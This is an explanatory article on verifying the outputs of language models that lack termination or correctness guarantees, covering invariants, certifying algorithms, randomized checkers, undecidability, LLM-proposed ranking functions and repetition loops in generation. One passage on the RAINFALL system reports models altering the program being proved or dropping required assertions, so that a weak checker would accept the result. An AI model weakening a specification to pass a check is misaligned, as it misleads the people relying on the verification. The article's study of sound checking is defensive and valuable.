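# Verifying the outputs of AI models that have no convergence guarantee

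## What guarantee does an ordinary algorithm have that a learned generator lacks?

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions for solving every problem of some kind. For many algorithms, a mathematician can prove in advance that they will stop and give the right answer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce answers to problems, including mathematical proofs and working software, but they come with no such guarantee. Engineers create these models by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the output resembles a large body of example text, and nobody wrote down the resulting procedure.

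Verification means showing that a program, or one of its outputs, meets a precise specification. A single proof about a classical algorithm covers every future run. Learned systems lack such a proof, so their outputs may need to be verified one at a time.

### A proof in two parts

Euclid's algorithm, which dates from about 300 BC, finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both without remainder. Divide the larger number by the smaller and keep the remainder, then divide the smaller number by that remainder, and go on until the remainder is zero. The last remainder before zero is the answer. For 252 and 105 the run takes three lines:

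252 = 2 × 105 + 42
105 = 2 × 42 + 21
42 = 2 × 21 + 0

The answer, 21, is correct because every line keeps the greatest common divisor the same. In the first line, any number that divides both 252 and 105 also divides 252 − 2 × 105, which is 42. Any number that divides both 105 and 42 also divides 2 × 105 + 42, which is 252. The pairs (252, 105) and (105, 42) therefore have the same common divisors, and so the same greatest one. The same reasoning applies to every later line. A fact that stays true through every step is called an invariant. The last pair is (21, 0), and its greatest common divisor is 21 because every number divides 0.

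A separate argument shows that the procedure stops. Each remainder is a non-negative whole number smaller than the one before, so the sequence 105, 42, 21, 0 cannot decrease forever. Gabriel Lamé proved in 1844 that the number of divisions never exceeds five times the number of decimal digits in the smaller input, so there are at most fifteen when that input is 105.

Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, turned this pattern into a general method. One first attaches a proposition to every connection in a program's flowchart and shows that each command, if it starts with its proposition true, leaves the next one true. One then shows that each step "decreases some entity which cannot decrease indefinitely". Alan Turing had proposed something close to the first part in a 1949 typescript, quoted in lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College. He suggested that the programmer make definite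 assertions that a reader can check one by one, and from which the correctness of the whole program follows.

The invariant alone gives partial correctness, which means that if the program returns an answer, the answer is right. Total correctness also requires a proof that the program always stops. The rules in Hoare's 1969 paper, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, became the standard way to write correctness proofs. Hoare states that they describe a program's results "provided that the program successfully terminates", and they offer no way to prove that it does.

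An algorithm can easily be partially correct without being totally correct. Euclid's original version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. This version is totally correct on positive integers, but if it starts with 5 and 0, it subtracts 0 from 5 forever. The invariant still holds at every step, and the algorithm never returns a wrong answer because it never returns an answer. It is therefore only partially correct when zero is allowed as an input.

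Programmers worked without termination guarantees long before language models existed, and sometimes the lack of one is unavoidable. Floyd pointed out that guaranteeing that certain mechanical proof procedures stop would mean "a fundamental loss of power". A program that searches all possible proofs will eventually find a proof of any provable statement, but it may run forever on an unprovable one.

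### Text drawn one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary coming next. A program around the network usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in. It repeats this until it draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

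As a result, a learned generator can give different answers to the same question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

Each step of Euclid's algorithm preserves an invariant, an exact relation between the current pair of numbers and the answer. A sampling step has no such invariant. It adds a token that was probable given the earlier ones, so if those contain a mistake, the new token often extends it.

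Training does not fill the hole. In its first and largest stage, pretraining, engineers fit the model to the distribution of a body of text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that this objective leads to errors even when the text contains none. Their argument turns the model into a classifier. Take a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and random errors, and count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. If err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_c the share of the mixture that this classifier gets wrong, then

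err ≥ 2 · err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold, which the authors argue is small after pretraining. In the birthday example, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is small, and no pattern in the data lets a classifier tell right from wrong for a person it has not read about. In the extreme case, err_c approaches one half and the bound on err approaches 1. In a milder and more usable form of the bound, if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

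This does not prove that every language model must err. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, as Kalai and colleagues note, and neither does one that only recites an error-free corpus, but both fit the distribution of text poorly. Later training could in principle push a model towards abstaining, but most of the tests developers use to judge their models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing raises the expected score. A follow-up, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), adds another source of error: when one name occurs with a task more often than another in the training text, the model can favour the common name even though the prompt supports the rare one. These results describe pressures towards error, but a learned generator lacks a guarantee simply because no theorem shows that its outputs will be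 correct.

Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained small transformers, the type of network that underlies language models, to find the greatest common divisor of pairs of numbers up to a million. With numbers written in base 10, the best model was right on 84.7% of random pairs. It had learned a short list of divisors, the products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25, instead of Euclid's algorithm. It output the largest one that divided both inputs, so it answered 1 on test pairs whose greatest common divisor was 21.

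The high score is an effect of the test, because about 61% of random pairs have no common divisor except 1. In base 997, Charton's model scored 61.3% while getting no other divisor below 100 right. Better-chosen training examples raised the base-10 model's score to 97.6%, though it still got only 48 of the divisors from 1 to 100 right. These networks are tiny by current standards, so their results are weak evidence of how well a large model would do at the task. But the results do show that randomness is not the underlying problem. Charton's models gave practically the same output for every pair with the same divisor and stopped every time, but they had no invariant.

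A length limit has the same weakness. The number of tokens still allowed is a decreasing quantity in Floyd's sense. It falls by one at each step and cannot go below zero, so the loop must end. But the proof depends only on the counter, and would hold even if the tokens were gibberish. Hoare considered the corresponding case in ordinary computing, where a machine abandons a program that has exceeded its time or storage limit. He advised proving that the program is correct if it finishes, and relying on the machine for a warning when it does not. By the same standard, a text cut off at its limit should not count as an answer, even if it looks finished.

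### What "convergence" can mean

People who say that a language model has no convergence guarantee may have any of three things in mind.

They may mean that the text might not end. An operator can settle that with a length limit, at the price just described.

They may mean that repeated attempts might never reach an acceptable answer, even if each attempt ends promptly. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) gives an example in which an AI prover worked on a 1966 Putnam competition problem and revised its failed proof in response to error messages from Lean, a program that checks proofs. The revisions kept the first attempt's flawed plan, and Lean never accepted any of them. Fresh attempts with the same amount of computing succeeded.

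Or they may mean that training might not bring the model to correct behaviour. There are theorems about this, but they rest on strong assumptions. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) study models that answer a question and then have to convince a checking program that the answer is right. They analyse a method that trains the model on records of successful exchanges. Suppose that the measure of success is a concave function of the parameters, so that training can't get stuck at a setting that is only locally best, and that some suitable setting exists. Then, in expectation, the method yields a model that passes the check on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs, after a number of examples that grows as 1/ε². They acknowledge that these assumptions may not hold in practice. Even if they do, the model may still fail on a share ε of inputs, and the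 theorem doesn't identify which ones.

The second meaning matters most for verification, so from here on "convergence guarantee" means a proof that a process reaches an acceptable answer in finite time, either with certainty or with a stated probability. A model can be trained to the best possible average performance and still lack this guarantee for a given question.

### Safety without liveness

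*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) generalized partial correctness and termination to safety and liveness properties, for programs made of several processes running at once. A safety property requires that something will not happen, and a liveness property requires that something must happen. Partial correctness is a safety property because it rules out stopping with a wrong result, while termination is a liveness property. Lamport needed the broader terms because few of the programs he studied were supposed to terminate. According to *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024), Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later showed that every correctness property of a program's execution combines a safety property and a liveness property.

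"Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. An autopilot that never issues a command satisfies the safety property "no wrong command is issued", even though the aircraft crashes.

For a language model, the distinction suggests splitting the job between a generator and a checker. The generator, here usually a learned model that samples its output, produces candidate answers. The checker accepts or rejects each candidate against a specification, a precise statement of what counts as a correct answer. A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, and complete if it never rejects a right answer that comes with the required evidence. For some problems that evidence is a certificate, extra data that lets a simple program confirm the answer. Neither soundness nor completeness is enough alone, since a checker can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

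Amit and colleagues define both properties to cover checkers that use randomness. Soundness means that for every input, every wrong answer and every possible generator, however powerful, the probability of acceptance is at most some small number s. Completeness means that there is an honest generator which, on every input, gets the right answer accepted with probability 1. These guarantees hold for every input, whereas a model's accuracy is an average over inputs. In their example, a student called Bob uses a model that scores 90% on algebra tests, and it answers his question with 42. Bob can't tell from the score whether this answer is among the 10% that are wrong. A sound checker tests that particular answer, and if it rejects, he can generate another or look for a better model.

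That advice describes a loop that keeps generating candidates while the checker has not accepted one. By Hoare's rule for loops, the condition that keeps a loop going is false when the loop stops. So if this loop stops, the checker has accepted an answer, and that answer meets the specification if the checker is sound. This proves partial correctness without assuming anything about the generator. Termination, the other half of Euclid's proof, has no counterpart here, because a rejected candidate need not bring the process any closer to success. A cap on the number of attempts will stop the program, but the program may then return no answer.

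Losing liveness, then, need not mean losing safety. Outside simple cases, safety depends on whether the checker is actually sound and whether its specification states the full requirement. For example, Charton's model gave 1 as the greatest common divisor of two numbers when the correct answer was 21. Because 1 divides both numbers, a checker whose specification required only a common divisor would have accepted that answer every time.

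## Can an answer be checked without trusting how it was produced?

A checker that accepts only the greatest common divisor must verify that no larger common divisor exists. It could run Euclid's algorithm, but that would solve the problem and make the generator unnecessary. Checking takes less computation if the generator supplies a little extra information with its answer.

Suppose that, given 252 and 105, a generator returns 21 and alongside it the numbers −2 and 5. The checker divides 252 by 21 and 105 by 21, finds no remainder either time, and does one line of arithmetic:

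252 × (−2) + 105 × 5 = −504 + 525 = 21

The two divisions show that 21 is a common divisor. The equation shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 252 and 105 also divides 252 × (−2) and 105 × 5, and so divides their sum, 21. An extended version of Euclid's algorithm finds −2 and 5 by working backwards through its divisions (21 = 105 − 2 × 42, and 42 = 252 − 2 × 105), but the proof would be just as valid if a language model had guessed them or a saboteur had sent them. No such pair exists for the answer 1, because 252s + 105t is a multiple of 21 for all integers s and t.

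### Certifying algorithms

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, use that name for algorithms that deliver evidence of this kind with every output. The checker receives an input x, an output y and a certificate w, which they also call a witness. The specification has two parts: a precondition φ(x), which legitimate inputs satisfy, and a postcondition ψ(x, y), which makes y a correct answer for x. The checker tests a third condition, W(x, y, w), and the scheme works if

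φ(x) and W(x, y, w) together imply ψ(x, y).

For the greatest common divisor, φ requires two non-negative whole numbers that are not both zero, and ψ requires that y be their greatest common divisor. W consists of the two divisions and the equation.

McConnell and colleagues also informally require that testing W be trivial and that the implication have a simple proof. Without the first requirement, W could simply restate ψ, and testing it would be the original problem again. Without the second, a complete log of the computation would count as a certificate, and anyone relying on it would first have to prove the whole program correct. The user does not need to know why a certificate always exists or how the program finds it, both of which can be hard.

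A bug led Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher to make this idea a design rule for LEDA, the software library they maintained for problems about graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) and connecting lines (edges). One of its programs tested whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without any edges crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared non-planar, together with a planar drawing of it. The bug was in the implementation, since the algorithm was known to be correct. The redesigned program supports each "no" with a piece of the graph that has one of two standard forms, neither of which can be drawn without crossings, and each "yes" with a description of a drawing. The planarity module has 900 lines of code, and the checkers for this evidence have 130.

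Short checkers can still be wrong. Another LEDA program finds a maximum matching, the largest possible set of edges in which no two share a vertex. Its certificate is a numbering of the vertices such that every edge either touches a vertex numbered 1 or connects two vertices with the same number, 2 or higher. If nᵢ vertices have the number i, no matching can contain more than

n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …

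edges, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each vertex numbered 1 can serve only one edge of the matching, and every other edge uses up two vertices with the same number. A matching that reaches this bound is therefore as large as possible. The program that finds it has 280 lines and the checker 26.

Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, tried to prove that short checker correct and found that it never tested whether the edges of the matching belong to the graph. In a graph where a hub has edges to three outer vertices, numbering the hub 1 and the others 0 gives a bound of 1, so the checker would accept a "matching" made of a single edge between two outer vertices, although the graph has no such edge. Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow (2019), in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, recall that LEDA's designers had considered their checkers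 too simple to need a proof, and that years of intensive use had revealed no error in the graph algorithms. LEDA's own code apparently never produced an invalid matching that the checker would have accepted because of the missing test. A generator that produces arbitrary outputs might well do so, which makes a proof of the checker more valuable when the generator is a learned model. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues eventually proved the correctness of a translation of the checker into another programming language, not of the original C++ code.

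### Why the generator drops out of the proof

A loop that returns only answers accepted by a sound checker is partially correct, meaning that any answer it returns is correct, but it may never return one. This holds however the generator works. If the generator also supplies a certificate, one can prove the checker sound in two separate steps. The first is to prove that the checker correctly tests W, the condition that the input, answer and certificate must satisfy together. The second is to prove that W and the precondition φ on the input together imply ψ, the postcondition that defines a correct answer.

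Suppose that x satisfies φ and that the checker accepts (x, y, w). Then W(x, y, w) holds by the first fact, and ψ(x, y) follows by the second. So y is a correct answer, even if an adversary built the generator after reading the checker's source code. Alkassar and colleagues state this as a theorem, and they used software to check the proofs of both facts.

The proof also assumes that the checker sees the real x and that the user receives the same y that the checker accepted. McConnell and colleagues warn that a program can tamper with its input. For example, a sorting program could replace the elements of a list with others, so checking that the output is in order is not enough. They propose that the checker keep a private copy of the input or control every change to it. For the same reason, the generator must not be able to modify the checker.

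### Checking with random questions

Some answers can be checked without a certificate if the checker may make random choices. Suppose a generator claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. Computing the product by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to test the claim with about 3n² multiplications. The checker draws a column x of n random bits, computes Bx and then A(Bx), and accepts C if the result equals Cx.

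A correct product always passes. To see how often a wrong one fails, let D = AB − C be the table of errors. Since C is wrong, some row z of D has an entry zₖ that is not zero. C can pass only if

z₁x₁ + z₂x₂ + … + zₙxₙ = 0.

With every other bit of x fixed, changing xₖ from 0 to 1 changes the sum by zₖ, so at most one of the two values makes the sum zero. Both values are equally likely, so a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2. The probability that it passes 20 independent draws of x is at most 1 in 2²⁰ (1,048,576). For n = 10,000, those 20 trials take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method.

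The bound holds even if an adversary chose C, provided that the checker draws x after C is fixed. Anyone who knows x in advance can construct a wrong C that passes. The bound applies to each wrong candidate separately, so a generator that submitted a million wrong products would more likely than not get at least one through. Ten more trials per candidate make each error about a thousand times rarer and take little computation, though not every checker that makes mistakes can be improved so easily.

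Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a more general theory of program checking from 1989 onwards. A program P is supposed to compute a function f, and the user wants to know whether its output for one input is right. The checker may also run P on other inputs. With high probability, it accepts if P is right on all inputs and rejects if P's output for the user's input is wrong. If P is right on that input but wrong elsewhere, the checker may accept or reject.

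One of their checkers deals with graph isomorphism, the question of whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their vertices. Suppose P answers that G and H are different. The checker secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its vertex names, and runs P to compare the result with G. If G and H differ, a correct program can always identify which one was picked. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no information about the choice, so P's answer matches it only half the time. Twenty rounds again bring the chance of accepting a wrong answer below one in a million.

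This technique works less well for a language model than for a conventional program, which is often right on all or nearly all inputs. A model that answers each question correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, passes 20 rounds only 12% of the time, so the checker would reject most of its correct answers. A certificate avoids this problem because the model has to be right only once.

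### When the answer is itself a program

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, lets a computer check a program from an untrusted supplier before running it. The computer, called the host, publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only the memory assigned to it. The supplier then sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. If the program reads item i of a list of n items, the proof must show that 0 ≤ i < n at that point. The host works out from the code what needs proving, and runs the program only after confirming that the proof establishes it. If someone alters the code on the way, the host rejects it unless the proof still shows that the altered code obeys the policy. In Necula's words, quoted by McConnell and colleagues, a host can thus "determine with certainty that it is safe to execute a program" from an untrusted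 source. "Safe" here means only that the program obeys the policy, so a safe program can still produce wrong results.

Translation validation applies the same approach to compilers, the programs that turn human-written code into instructions for a processor. Proving that a large compiler will translate every program correctly takes a huge amount of work. In 1998, Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed checking each translation after the compiler has made it. If the compiler has replaced 2 × i with i + i, the validator has to prove that the two are equal for every i. The compiler can make this easier by recording which part of its output corresponds to which part of the source code. Some steps have many acceptable results, such as choosing which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage. For these steps, the validator only has to confirm that the compiler's choice is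 legal, which is much easier than confirming that it is the best one.

McConnell and colleagues prove that, in principle, every deterministic program with a formal correctness proof has a certifying version that runs about as fast. Its certificate consists of the program's text, the proof and a record of the run. They call the construction impractical because people use certificates mainly when they cannot prove the program correct. AI systems that write formal proofs have since weakened that objection.

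### Answers without short certificates

SAT solvers are programs that decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. If the answer is yes, the assignment is a certificate. If it is no, the solver can supply a chain of deductions that ends in a contradiction. Take these four conditions:

p or q
p or not q
not p or q
not p or not q

The first two together imply p, and the last two imply not p, so no assignment satisfies all four. Modern solvers can write such deductions to a file as they work, and a separate program then checks each step.

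These chains can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a 200-terabyte proof that a certain colouring of the whole numbers is impossible. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that some families of unsatisfiable problems need chains whose length grows exponentially if each step may only combine two conditions, as in the example. Another kind of certificate might be shorter, but complexity theory gives reason to doubt that short ones always exist. McConnell and colleagues prove that a question belongs to the class NP ∩ coNP if both its yes and no answers have certificates of polynomial size that can be checked in polynomial time. If satisfiability belonged to this class, NP and coNP would be the same, and most complexity theorists expect them to differ.

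A checker can sometimes query the generator instead of reading a long certificate. *Making IP=PSPACE Practical* (2023) describes a solver that certifies its results this way, so the user has to trust only the short program that sends the queries. *iSMC* (2026) applies the method to model checking, which tests whether a system can reach a forbidden state. The checker and the solver translate a logical formula into a polynomial, and the checker requests the polynomial's values at points other than the 0 and 1 of ordinary logic. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at no more than d points, so if the solver substitutes a false polynomial, a check at a random point will probably reveal it. The solver has to compute all these values exactly, so the method suits conventional software better than a language model.

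### Programs that no checker can settle

Questions about what programs do face a more fundamental obstacle than the length of a certificate. Alan Turing's halting problem of 1936 is to determine whether a given program stops on a given input, and no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose some program H could. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text. If H answers yes, D runs forever, and if H answers no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D.

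Even with certificates, a checker cannot always confirm that a program runs forever. If a program stops, the number of steps it takes is a certificate, because a checker can run it for that many steps and confirm that it stops. Suppose every program that runs forever also had a certificate, and a sound checker could test any proposed certificate in finite time. One computer could then run a given program while a second tested all possible certificates in order of length. One of the two would eventually finish, so together they would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So for any sound checker that always gives a verdict, some programs run forever and have no certificate that it would accept.

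Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. One such property is computing greatest common divisors correctly. For any program p and input x, one can write a program that runs p on x, ignores the result, and then carries out Euclid's algorithm. This program computes greatest common divisors if and only if p stops on x, so a checker that gave the right verdict on every supposed divisor program would solve the halting problem. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) lists the absence of memory errors and the equivalence of two programs among the properties that fall under the theorem. Because equivalence is undecidable, a sound validator for compilers must reject some correct translations.

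None of this affects the check that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 105, because that check concerns a single output. The difficulty arises when a model's answer is a program and the specification covers all its future runs. Even then, the theorems rule out only a checker that is right about every program. A sound checker can still handle many of the programs people write, particularly if the generator supplies a reason why the program meets the specification.

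### A certificate that a program stops

The usual certificate that a program terminates is a ranking function, a whole number that falls at every pass through a loop and is not negative while the loop is running. This is Floyd's decreasing quantity, and the remainder in Euclid's algorithm is an example. Every deterministic program that always stops has a ranking function, since the number of remaining passes is one. The difficulty is finding one in a form that lets a checker prove that it falls.

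Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, use the following loop as an example. While x is greater than 0, subtract y from x and then add 1 to y. If y starts out negative, x grows at first:

| Passes completed | x | y | (y − 1)² + 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −2 | 19 |
| 1 | 7 | −1 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 17 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 14 |
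| 6 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| 7 | −2 | 5 | 12 |

Li and colleagues prove that no ranking function of the form ax + by + c works for this loop. They instead use a pair of functions, −y and x. On every pass, −y falls until y is positive, and from then on x falls.

A single quadratic function also works. *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs* (Medley and Manolios, 2026) gives one for a mirror image of this loop, which adds y to x and then lowers y by 1. Reversing the sign of y gives the function in the last column of the table. Each pass changes its value from (y − 1)² + 2x to y² + 2(x − y), which is exactly 1 lower whatever x and y are. While the loop runs, x is at least 1, so the function is at least 2. The function starts at 19 here, so the loop can make at most 18 passes, and it actually makes seven. Two lines of algebra are enough to check the function, even though finding it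 takes some ingenuity.

Li and colleagues explicitly assume in the algebra that whole numbers can grow without limit. They leave overflow, where a number becomes too large for its space in memory, to a separate check. The termination proof is incomplete on a real machine without that check.

### Language models that guess, and tools that check

Language models are good at predicting whether a program stops. Sultan and colleagues gave several 2025 models the 2,328 termination tasks of a software verification competition. GPT-5's F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1, was 0.98 on programs that stop and 0.97 on those that may run forever. The competition's rules required a certificate for a verdict that a program may run forever, in this case a description of an infinite run. A conventional tool, UAutomizer, confirmed the certificate for only 41.4% of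 GPT-5's correct verdicts of this kind. Most of the rejected certificates had the right format but described a run that the tool did not accept. Verdicts that a program always stops needed no certificate, so a user would have had to rely on the model's average record.

Several newer systems ask the model for the certificate. *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* (2024) described an early one, LOOPY, which had a model propose ranking functions for C programs and passed them to a formal checker. LIFT, which *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* presented at ICML in 2026, has the model propose an upper limit on the number of passes through a loop. Such a limit can be far too high and still prove that the loop ends, whereas a ranking function has to fall at every pass. A sound procedure tests each proposed limit, and if a limit fails, LIFT tells the model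 what went wrong. LIFT proved termination for 152 of 171 benchmark programs. When Li and colleagues reran it on the 170 of these that do terminate, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with at most six queries and 30 minutes per program, it proved termination for 140. The number of proofs LIFT finds depends on the model and the budget, but the checking procedure ensures that each proof is sound.

Li and colleagues' system, RAINFALL, inserts four blank slots into a program. The model fills them with code that records the ranking function's value before and after each pass through the loop, and with assertions about that value. The assertions state that the value has fallen, that it was not negative, and that the loop ends once it becomes negative. UAutomizer then tries to prove that the assertions hold in every run. With the same DeepSeek model, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 C programs.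 PROTON, the winner of the 2026 competition in this category, proved 311, and UAutomizer on its own proved 283. RAINFALL and PROTON together proved 346.

Because the model writes into the program, RAINFALL needs two more checks before it calls UAutomizer. The first compares the program with the original. In the example loop, a model may replace the command that subtracts y from x with one that subtracts 1, which makes x a valid ranking function for the altered program rather than the original. The second check looks for missing assertions. A model may offer the pair −y and x but omit the requirement that x must fall in the second phase, and a loop that runs forever could then satisfy the remaining assertions. On the 170-program suite, the comparison with the original caught 3 errors, the search for missing assertions caught 16, and UAutomizer caught 5. In most of the rejected attempts, then,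 the model had weakened the specification or changed the problem, and a checker that tested only the submitted assertions could have accepted them.

UAutomizer's rejections often help the model. In the same example, a model proposed −y and x − 2. UAutomizer reported that the loop could go from x = 1, y = 1 to x = 0, y = 2, and that both functions were already negative before this last pass. With that counterexample in its prompt, the model changed x − 2 to x, and the proof succeeded.

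Medley and Manolios worked with ACL2s, a proof assistant that accepts a recursive function, one that calls itself, only after a proof that it terminates. One of their hardest cases was a function that calls itself with 3a and 2b in place of a and b while 0 < a < b. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b found a valid ranking function, 3b/a rounded down, in two of twenty attempts. Each call turns 3b/a into 2b/a, a drop of b/a, which is greater than 1 while the function keeps calling itself.

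The model was weaker at breaking problems into parts. When Medley and Manolios merged two functions that the model could handle separately, it often failed on the result, even when they explained how they had merged them. In their best system, ACL2s mechanically splits a function into its loops, the model proposes a ranking function for each loop that ACL2s cannot handle, and ACL2s assembles the proof. This system solved 39% more of the merged problems than the model alone, and more than three times as many as ACL2s' built-in analysis alone.

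All these benchmarks consist of fairly small programs, many of them public. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen some of the programs and their ranking functions in training, and Medley and Manolios created their merged problems partly to avoid this. Memorisation would inflate the success rates, but it could not make an accepted proof wrong, because a memorised ranking function proves termination just as well as one the model worked out.

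RAINFALL did not finish a proof for nine of the 170 programs in the suite. For five of them, the model had proposed ranking functions that UAutomizer could not verify within its 60-second limit. Given ten minutes, UAutomizer verified three of the five, so it had rejected correct answers because it ran out of time. On hard problems, gpt-oss-120b sometimes got stuck in its own reasoning. In one case it tried adding 3,121 to a formula, then 3,122, then 3,123, and so on until it reached its output limit.

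## Will a loop of generating and checking ever finish?

A loop of generating and checking can fail to finish because the checker rejects every answer, or because a single attempt runs on without producing one. If a model stays stuck in its reasoning until it reaches its output limit, the checker has nothing to accept or reject.

### When one output does not end

A language model's network gives every token a probability above zero, including the end token that stops the text. If the end token's probability never falls below some fixed ξ > 0, the chance that the text is still running after t tokens is at most (1 − ξ)^t, which approaches zero as t grows. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) proved that such a ξ exists whenever the network's internal values stay within bounds, as they do in common designs.

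Most programs do not sample from the full list of tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws from the k most probable, and nucleus or top-p sampling draws from the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. All of these methods discard unlikely tokens at every step, and the end token may be among them. Welleck and colleagues built a small network that always ranks the end token last. Its text ends with probability 1 under full sampling but never ends under any method that drops even the least likely token.

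That network is artificial, so they also tested real ones, including GPT-2, a language model from 2019. When GPT-2 continued Wikipedia passages with greedy decoding, 37.9% of the continuations had not ended after 500 tokens. One of their remedies is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step. Another is to redesign the model so that the end token's probability rises with each step. The redesign eliminated the unfinished texts but raised GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 20.9 to 27.3.

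Theorists call a model tight if full sampling ends with probability 1. A model can fail to be tight even if the end token always has some chance of being chosen. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that can only write the letter "a" or stop. Its chance of stopping is 50% at the first step, then 27%, 12%, 5% and so on, falling so fast that the text ends only about 70% of the time.

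If they fall more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of still running after n steps is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

The chance that the text is still going falls to zero, so the text ends with probability 1. Its average length is still infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. According to a lemma in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a model is tight, meaning its text ends with probability 1, if its chances of stopping at each step, given that the text has not stopped yet, add up to infinity.

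Du and colleagues prove that transformers are always tight, meaning that they stop generating with probability 1. The theorem applies only to sampling from the model's full distribution, and it gives no useful limit on the length of a text.

### Models that repeat themselves until the limit

In practice, texts that fail to end usually repeat themselves. Each repetition of a line makes the next one more probable, and *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) works out when the model can still escape. Under top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.9 or more becomes the only candidate. Once that holds at every position in the repeated line, the loop is locked and can't end. Chen and Wang fed repeated passages to eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and calculated the chance of escape. Top-p sampling locked between 71% and 100% of the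 passages, depending on the model, while sampling from the full distribution locked none.

A small chance of escaping a loop helps little when the output has a length limit. Suppose that a repeated 20-token line has a 0.1% chance of ending its loop at each repetition. A limit of 3,000 tokens allows 150 repetitions, and the loop continues through all of them 86% of the time. Chen and Wang saw the same effect in free generation. They turned truncation off but kept the low temperature, a setting that favours probable tokens. With these settings, 53 of 360 outputs from the model Qwen3-4B still looped to the limit, compared with 59 with the default settings.

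Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are especially prone to looping, or repeating the same text. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37%. Another small model looped in 30%, while its teacher, the larger model it had learned to imitate, looped in only 4%. Raising the temperature removed most loops, but the small models' responses were still much longer than their teacher's.

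Unfinished responses rarely contain a right answer. In *Token Budget Saturation*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 AIME problems with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model finished reasoning on 56.5% of the problems and got 96.5% of those right. It was still reasoning at the limit on the other 43.5%, and only 11.5% of those runs contained a right answer. Some of them might have succeeded with more tokens, so the 43.5% doesn't estimate how many would run forever.

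A larger token limit does not solve the problem for small models. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave seven open models 32,000 tokens to write or analyse programs. In several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the runs used all their tokens before starting an answer, and 94% of all such runs contained a loop. Some runs reach the limit without repeating themselves word for word. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a 26-billion-parameter model failed to finish 34 of 48 runs on three prompts known to cause trouble, and in half of those 34 it was still correcting itself at the limit.

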